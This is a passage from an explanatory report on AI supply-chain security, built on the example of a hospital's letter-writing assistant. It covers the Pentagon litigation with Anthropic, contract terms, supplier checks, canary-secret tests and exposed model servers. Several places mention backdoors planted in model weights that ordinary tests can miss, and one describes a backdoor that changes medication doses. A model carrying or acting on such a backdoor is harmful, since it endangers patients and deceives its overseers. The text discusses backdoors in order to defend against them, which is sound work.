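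The two rulings disagree less about the statutes than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The rulings disagree more sharply about why the government acted. Lin found that it retaliated for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found a contract dispute.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department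 of War*). The exclusion under section 4713 stands until a court rules otherwise.

### What the dispute means for other buyers

The technical evidence supports part of each side's case. Lin was right to give weight to Anthropic's lack of access to deployed copies. But she also relied on the Department's tests of new versions, and the government offered no evidence that those tests would miss tampering. It could have made a stronger case by citing research showing that ordinary tests can miss a planted backdoor. That argument would have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors, however, and would not have shown that Anthropic was likely to plant one.

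A trained refusal differs from a backdoor because the supplier discloses its policy and the customer can test the model on the tasks it needs. It can still reduce availability. A hospital whose model refused to write about overdoses would have trouble writing some of its letters, however good the developer's reasons. A private buyer can deal with this by running those tests before signing and keeping a second model for the tasks the first refuses.

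A customer of a hosted model is more exposed than the Department was, because the supplier can change the service without delivering anything new to inspect. The hospital has its own copy of open weights, so it is in much the same position as the Department.

CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the D.C. Circuit's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into grounds for excluding companies that sell to the US government. The scope of an exclusion also matters to contractors that only use the supplier's model as a tool. During the California case, government lawyers said that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, or from writing military software with it under a general licence, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Those assurances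 concerned the designation that Lin later set aside, so they may not apply to section 4713.

### Liability caps, indemnities and audit rights

When a supplier's failure costs a customer money, the contract determines how much the customer can recover. A liability cap sets the most that one side can claim from the other. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 set this cap, with exceptions, at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Terms like these also usually exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits.

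Suppose the hospital pays its provider €2,000 a month under such a contract, and a breach at the provider costs the hospital €200,000 in investigation, letters to patients and legal advice. The cap is €24,000, so the hospital bears at least €176,000. A cheaper AI service would leave the hospital with more of the loss, because the cap falls with the price while the harm depends on the data. Larger customers often negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches, but a small hospital may have more success limiting its losses by sending the provider less data.

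The cap binds only the parties to the contract. It does not limit what patients can claim from the hospital under the GDPR or how much a regulator can fine the hospital.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of claims by other people. AI developers mostly offer indemnities for intellectual property claims. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed someone's rights, subject to exclusions such as a customer's own modifications. This would not help a hospital whose patient sued over a wrong dose, unless the hospital had negotiated a wider promise. In return, customers usually indemnify the developer against claims that arise from the customer's data or from breaches of the usage policy.

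Free software offers neither protection. LiteLLM publishes the core of its gateway under the MIT licence, "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". The licence also disclaims all liability, although some national laws do not let anyone exclude liability for deliberate harm. A hospital that lost data through the October release could probably have claimed little under the licence, even though the gateway handled all the hospital's requests.

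Audit rights let a customer check a supplier before anything goes wrong. Article 28 of the GDPR requires processors to allow audits, including inspections, but suppliers' standard terms commonly offer an accountant's report first and restrict visits to the premises. These limits are partly reasonable, because thousands of customers could not all inspect the same data centre. The hospital should still keep the right to inspect directly after a breach, when an older report is least informative. A bank buying the same service for a critical function needs the full inspection rights that DORA prescribes, and large cloud companies offer special terms for financial customers.

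Public hospitals can begin with the EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, which include a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover matters such as data, documentation and cybersecurity but leave liability to the rest of the contract, so the hospital has to negotiate the cap on liability itself. It should also ask whether the supplier has insurance, since an indemnity from an insolvent company may pay nothing.

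## How can the duties be divided and checked in practice?

The law makes the hospital accountable for its letter-writing assistant but does not assign most of the daily work. Someone has to check each new weights file, read the provider's audit report, and decide what to do if the report does not arrive.

### The hospital's division of duties

The assistant depends on five outside parties. The table covers all three security properties for each of them.

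| Party | Property | Who acts | What the contract should say | Evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Confidentiality | The hospital removes patients' details before fine-tuning, in case the model can store and reveal them | Nothing beyond the licence | Staff find no names in a random sample of letters | Release no letters |
| | Integrity | The developer signs the weights and the contractor checks the signature | The contractor must name the base model and its hash | A valid signature and a matching hash | Use another base model |
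| | Availability | The hospital keeps a copy of the base weights | The licence allows continued use | The copy loads and answers test prompts | Postpone the launch |
| Contractor | Confidentiality | The contractor works in storage that the hospital controls | No other use of the letters, no unapproved subcontractors, deletion at the end | The hospital's access log and a signed deletion statement | Revoke access and withhold the last payment |
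| | Integrity | The contractor records its data and settings and signs the result | The hospital may test before accepting | The records, the signature and a comparison with the base model | Reject the weights |
| | Availability | The contractor hands over weights, code and records | Payment depends on complete delivery | Someone else runs the model from the delivered files | Withhold payment |
| Inference provider | Confidentiality | The provider stores no prompts and limits staff access | Zero retention, deletion dates for uploads, notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach | An audit report, and attestation if available | Send no patients' notes |
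| | Integrity | The provider runs the hospital's weights | The weights' hash, the number format and notice of changes | A monthly comparison with the hospital's own copy | Run the comparison, and use the backup until it passes |
| | Availability | The provider maintains the service and helps the hospital leave | An availability target and 90 days' notice of termination | The hospital's log of failed requests | Start a log and test the backup |
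| Cloud company | Confidentiality | The provider limits what its host can read | The provider names its host and passes on the same duties | The host's own audit report | Ask for another host, or leave |
| | Integrity | The provider checks the weights' hash whenever a server starts | The provider answers for its host's failures | A log of those checks | Compare drafts weekly |
| | Availability | The hospital picks a backup provider on a different cloud | Both providers list their hosts and announce changes | The two lists have no host in common | Assume both can fail together |
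| Gateway maintainers | Confidentiality | The hospital restricts where the gateway can send data | No contract | Network records show only approved destinations | Block its traffic and replace its keys |
| | Integrity | The maintainers sign releases, and the hospital waits a few days and checks them | No contract | A valid signature and a record of the expected source code | Keep the previous version |
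| | Availability | The hospital keeps the last working version | No contract | A test restore succeeds | Have doctors practise with a letter template |

Only the contractor and the inference provider negotiate contracts with the hospital. The other nine rows depend on one of those two contracts, on a public licence or on the hospital's own work. Each row needs a named employee and a date for the next check, because audit reports and test results go out of date.

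Some of this evidence is weak. A contractor can sign a deletion statement and still have a forgotten backup, which is why the table puts the letters in the hospital's storage from the start. Sampling can also miss names. If staff find none in 200 random letters, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all the letters contain a name, but in a collection of 20,000 that could still mean almost 300 letters.

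The contract should say that the deadline for a breach notice runs from when the provider suspects a breach, because confirming a loss can take days, as it did for Notion.

### Controls that need no supplier's agreement

The hospital can reduce what a supplier could leak by sending it less data. For each letter, the hospital's own program can select only the notes needed, replace the patient's name, address and date of birth with placeholders, and restore these details when the draft comes back. It should make the replacements before the text reaches the gateway, so that a malicious gateway release receives placeholders instead of these details. The notes are still not anonymous, because a rare disease and the name of a small village may be enough to identify a patient. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners advise organisations to consider what else someone could derive from their data. The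 hospital can use invented patients in its evaluation sets.

A supplier that needs access to the hospital's storage should get a credential that opens one folder, allows one kind of action and expires quickly. Typically, the contractor's program proves its identity to the hospital's login service, receives a token that works for 15 minutes, and requests another when it expires. A one-year key stolen at a random moment remains valid for six months on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for the token. The key behind LiteLLM's October release had leaked in May, so a one-month limit would have made it useless by then.

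Short-lived tokens don't stop an intruder who stays inside the contractor's systems and keeps requesting new ones, so the hospital should be able to disable the contractor's account at once. It should also accept requests only from the contractor's network. Finally, it needs to check the folder for other keys, like those found in Cursor's records.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, recommends logging what third-party components do in order to detect unusual behaviour. Suppose the contractor normally reads 200 letters a day from a store of 20,000. An alert set at 1,000 letters would go off after an intruder had copied 5% of the store, but if nobody saw it until the next morning, the intruder could have copied the rest. A hard limit of 1,000 letters a day would stop the copying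 without anyone having to react. The hospital should store the log where the contractor cannot alter it.

The assistant needs only to read the notes for one letter and save a draft. It cannot browse the web or send anything, and a doctor releases the finished letter. The hospital can also add an ordinary program that compares every medicine and dose in the draft with the patient's record and highlights any difference. If the record is right, this check would catch a dose changed by a backdoor, a substituted model or an accidental error, but it would not catch a missing diagnosis.

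Cutting off a supplier after a breach takes practice, and differs from switching to a backup during an outage. Staff have to disable the supplier's account, end its open sessions, block its network addresses, replace every key it held and ask it to delete the hospital's data. In a rehearsal, they should then try the old keys from outside the hospital to confirm that the keys no longer work. Rehearsals often reveal a forgotten key in a script, or a second system that stops because it used the same account. They also show how long the cutoff takes, so that the hospital can work on doing it faster.

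### Ways of checking a supplier

The costs in this table are rough estimates for a small hospital checking one supplier.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's policies, subcontractors and data locations | False or outdated answers, and breaches the supplier has not noticed | A few hours |
| Certificate or accountant's report | Whether an outsider examined the supplier's controls | Services outside its scope and hidden behaviour in a model | Half a day to read |
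| Outside scan | Old software, exposed servers and leaked passwords | Anything inside the supplier's network | Nothing for a basic scan, thousands of euros a year for a rating service |
| Audit right | Real logs, settings and staff practice | Whatever falls outside the sample | Often tens of thousands of euros with outside auditors |
| Technical test | Which model is answering, or whether planted secrets leak | Faults that the test was not designed to find | Often under a euro in requests, plus days of staff time to set up |
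| Incident drill | Whether the supplier's emergency contact answers and can trace the hospital's data | Whether the supplier would notice a real intrusion | Half a day for each side |

Questionnaires are more useful when they ask for something the supplier has to produce. A supplier can answer yes to "Do you restrict access to prompts?" without checking, but somebody has to look up how many staff could read the hospital's prompts last month. The contract can then make the answers binding. The hospital might also run a drill, calling the provider's emergency number on a Friday evening to ask which of its keys anyone had used in the past 24 hours.

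A small hospital could reasonably use its right to audit only after a serious breach, and spend most of its checking time reading the provider's report, running the model comparison and holding one drill a year.

### Fake secrets in two million prompts

Technical tests can reveal theft that the supplier has missed. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, used canaries, which are fake secrets that nobody has an honest reason to use. From July to November 2026, Moore's team put a different secret in each of about two million prompts and sent each prompt to one provider. The secrets included passwords, unique web addresses and keys to empty Amazon accounts. The team controlled the systems on which a thief would have to try them, so it could trace any attempt to the prompt that had leaked.

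*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached and that some services ignored customers' zero-retention settings. Faisal adds that the three providers had not known about the breaches and that some resellers logged prompts. A questionnaire would have missed the breaches, because even an honest provider would have reported none.

As a result, OpenRouter dropped three providers and stopped treating 125 endpoints as eligible for zero-retention requests, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Miller (2026) points out in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one of the three apparently ran only protected hardware. Providers that run only such hardware together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three, but the sample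 is too small to show that they are less secure than others. Miller still sees value in the hardware because its attestation reports can go into public logs, which would let an auditor check months later what code ran on a given day.

A hospital could run a small version with invented patients. It might put one group of canaries (fake passwords and web addresses) only in the contractor's training letters, another in prompts that pass through the gateway, and a third in prompts sent straight to the provider. If someone used only secrets from the second group, the hospital would suspect the gateway first. If thieves stole every prompt but tried only one secret in a hundred, 20 canaries would have only an 18% chance of exposing them, while 300 would have a 95% chance. Finding no canaries in use would prove little, since a thief may keep a prompt without using anything in it. A visit to a canary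 web address is weaker evidence than the use of a canary password, because some security filters open links automatically.

### Black Kite's scan of 18,160 AI suppliers

Black Kite (2026), a company that rates suppliers' security, published a scan of 18,160 AI companies on 10 November. The scan flagged at least one critical unpatched flaw at about 6,200 of them (34.2%). eSecurity Planet's headline, *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026), presents this as fact, but Black Kite's research chief calls each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

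In *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*, Hinton (2026) explains that Black Kite got the number from a scanner that reads the version of a supplier's software from outside and looks up the critical flaws known for that version. The scanner does not test whether an attacker could exploit those flaws. It would also often still flag the software if the supplier had installed a fix that leaves the version number unchanged.

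Black Kite checked one flaw, Rapid Reset, more closely. It lets an attacker knock a web server offline, but only if the server has a feature called HTTP/2 switched on. Version numbers suggested that 2,902 companies were exposed. Direct tests confirmed the exposure at 963, found the feature switched off at 1,059, and were inconclusive for 880 that sat behind other companies' networks. Fewer than half of the companies that Black Kite could check were exposed. Black Kite counted only the confirmed 963, but Hinton reports no similar test for the other flaws. Rapid Reset may depend on an unusually strict condition, so this result does not justify halving the 34.2%.

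Black Kite found that 9.8% of companies had flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Excluding Rapid Reset lowers that figure to 5.5%.

Comparing suppliers by such scores can mislead a buyer. Black Kite found employee logins in records stolen by malware for 1.7% of companies with ten or fewer staff and 60% of those with more than 1,000. Large companies have more computers to infect, and Black Kite has not calculated a rate per employee. The share of companies affected was 13.9% for data and labelling companies and 4.1% for developers of models and platforms. The hospital could ask its contractor whether any staff logins have appeared in such records and, if so, whether it has replaced them.

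Black Kite recommends continuous monitoring of suppliers, a service it sells. Some insurers refuse cover to companies below a set score, so a supplier can lose its insurance because of a false flag. The general finding is still plausible, because slow patching is common well beyond AI. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data on 1,293 firms from Detectify, another security vendor. Between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old. These percentages are shares of flaws rather than firms, so they don't show whether AI suppliers do better or worse than others.

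### What buyers know about their own supply chains

Plexal and the Oxford centre studied the buyers' side with a multiple-choice survey, sent to participants before a workshop in September 2025. Eighteen people from 13 organisations answered, and the organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group. Fourteen people (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) said it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

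The 18 respondents were not a random sample. Some came from the same organisation, and many worked in security or in companies that sell it. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share with poor visibility could be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. An ordinary hospital probably knows less about its suppliers than these respondents do, so the survey may understate the problem, but it cannot be used to estimate its size reliably.

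The workshop's discussion is more useful than the percentages. The 17 participants helped to identify what Plexal and GCSCC call grey zones, where nobody clearly has control or responsibility. These include outsourced data labelling, hosted models, automatic software updates and AI tools that staff use without permission. The hospital's table would not cover the last of these, because a doctor who pastes notes into a personal chatbot account adds a sixth supplier that nobody has checked.

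### Small buyers and shared checks

A large provider will generally not rewrite its terms for a small hospital that pays €2,000 a month, or open its data centre to the hospital's auditors. The rows in the table that need a special contract term are therefore largely unrealistic for such a hospital. It can still compare providers' standard terms before choosing, and it can remove names, limit credentials and test the model without anyone's consent.

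Customers can also share the cost of checking. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes suppliers' answers to a standard questionnaire in a free registry, and EU rules allow several banks to hire one team to audit a common supplier. Hospitals could do the same through a purchasing group, and 30 hospitals splitting a €30,000 audit equally would each pay €1,000. OpenRouter's response to the canary test had a similar effect, since its decision to drop some providers protected all of its customers from them. But a shared audit covers what the customers have in common, so it won't examine the settings of one hospital's account, and any problem the auditors miss will be missed for all 30 hospitals.

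Regulators can inspect suppliers that a small buyer cannot. The EU's financial supervisors directly oversee 19 critical technology suppliers. A hospital that buys cloud services from one of them may benefit from any fixes the supervisors require, but it has no right to see the findings, and its inference provider is probably not among the 19. Data-protection authorities can investigate any company that processes patients' data, but they often start after a complaint or a breach.

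### Running the model in-house

The hospital could avoid the inference provider and its cloud host by running the model on its own machines. Patients' notes would stay inside the building, nobody could substitute another model without getting into the hospital's systems, and no provider could close the account. The hospital would still depend on the developer, the contractor and the makers of the software that runs the model. It would also take on the provider's security work, which many organisations that run their own AI servers do badly.

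Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, by default answers only requests from the same computer, but it asks for no login (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). If someone opens it to the internet, perhaps so that colleagues can use it from home, any stranger can run, copy or add models. The security company Rapid7 scanned for such servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 (54.8%). The signs were entries in the servers' lists of models, such as a model loaded from a bare numerical internet address, which appeared on 1,817 servers. The scan could not detect visitors who left no such entry, and an entry does not prove that anyone took data.

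Gateways have the same problem. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet accepted "sk-1234", the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). Anyone who tried that key could have reached the owner's keys for model providers. Exposing a gateway to the internet is itself questionable, so the share may not hold for other gateways.

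Larger counts of exposed systems need more careful interpretation. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses where programs answer requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check at the web server. Some programs check a key themselves after the web server lets a request through, so the figure does not show that the other 98% would have accepted requests from anyone. One organisation can also have many endpoints, and the total does not show how many belonged to companies, hobbyists or researchers running decoys.

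Such counts also depend heavily on how long the scanning lasts. Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on a single date, while Indusface's *Agentic AI Security* cites an investigation that found 175,000 over 293 days. A long scan includes machines that were online only briefly, and may count one machine several times if its address changes. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, reports that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months, but this growth doesn't necessarily mean that new users were less careful than earlier ones.

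These scans have flaws, but they show that thousands of owners have left AI servers open. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* notes that such servers lack the central monitoring and access controls of a commercial platform. A hospital that runs its own model needs a firewall, logins, timely updates, and someone who will notice a strange entry in the list of models, even at the weekend.

Cost may decide whether the hospital hosts the model itself. If it drafts 40 letters an hour for ten hours a day, 250 days a year, it needs 100,000 drafts a year. At Fable 5's launch price, each draft would cost 4.5 cents, for a total of $4,500. One suitable processor at $2 an hour, running all year, would cost $17,520, and a spare would double that, before staff costs. In-house hosting makes most sense for a hospital that already has staff running servers day and night. Other hospitals would probably protect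 their patients better by using a hosted model, sending it as little data as possible and keeping a tested copy of the weights.
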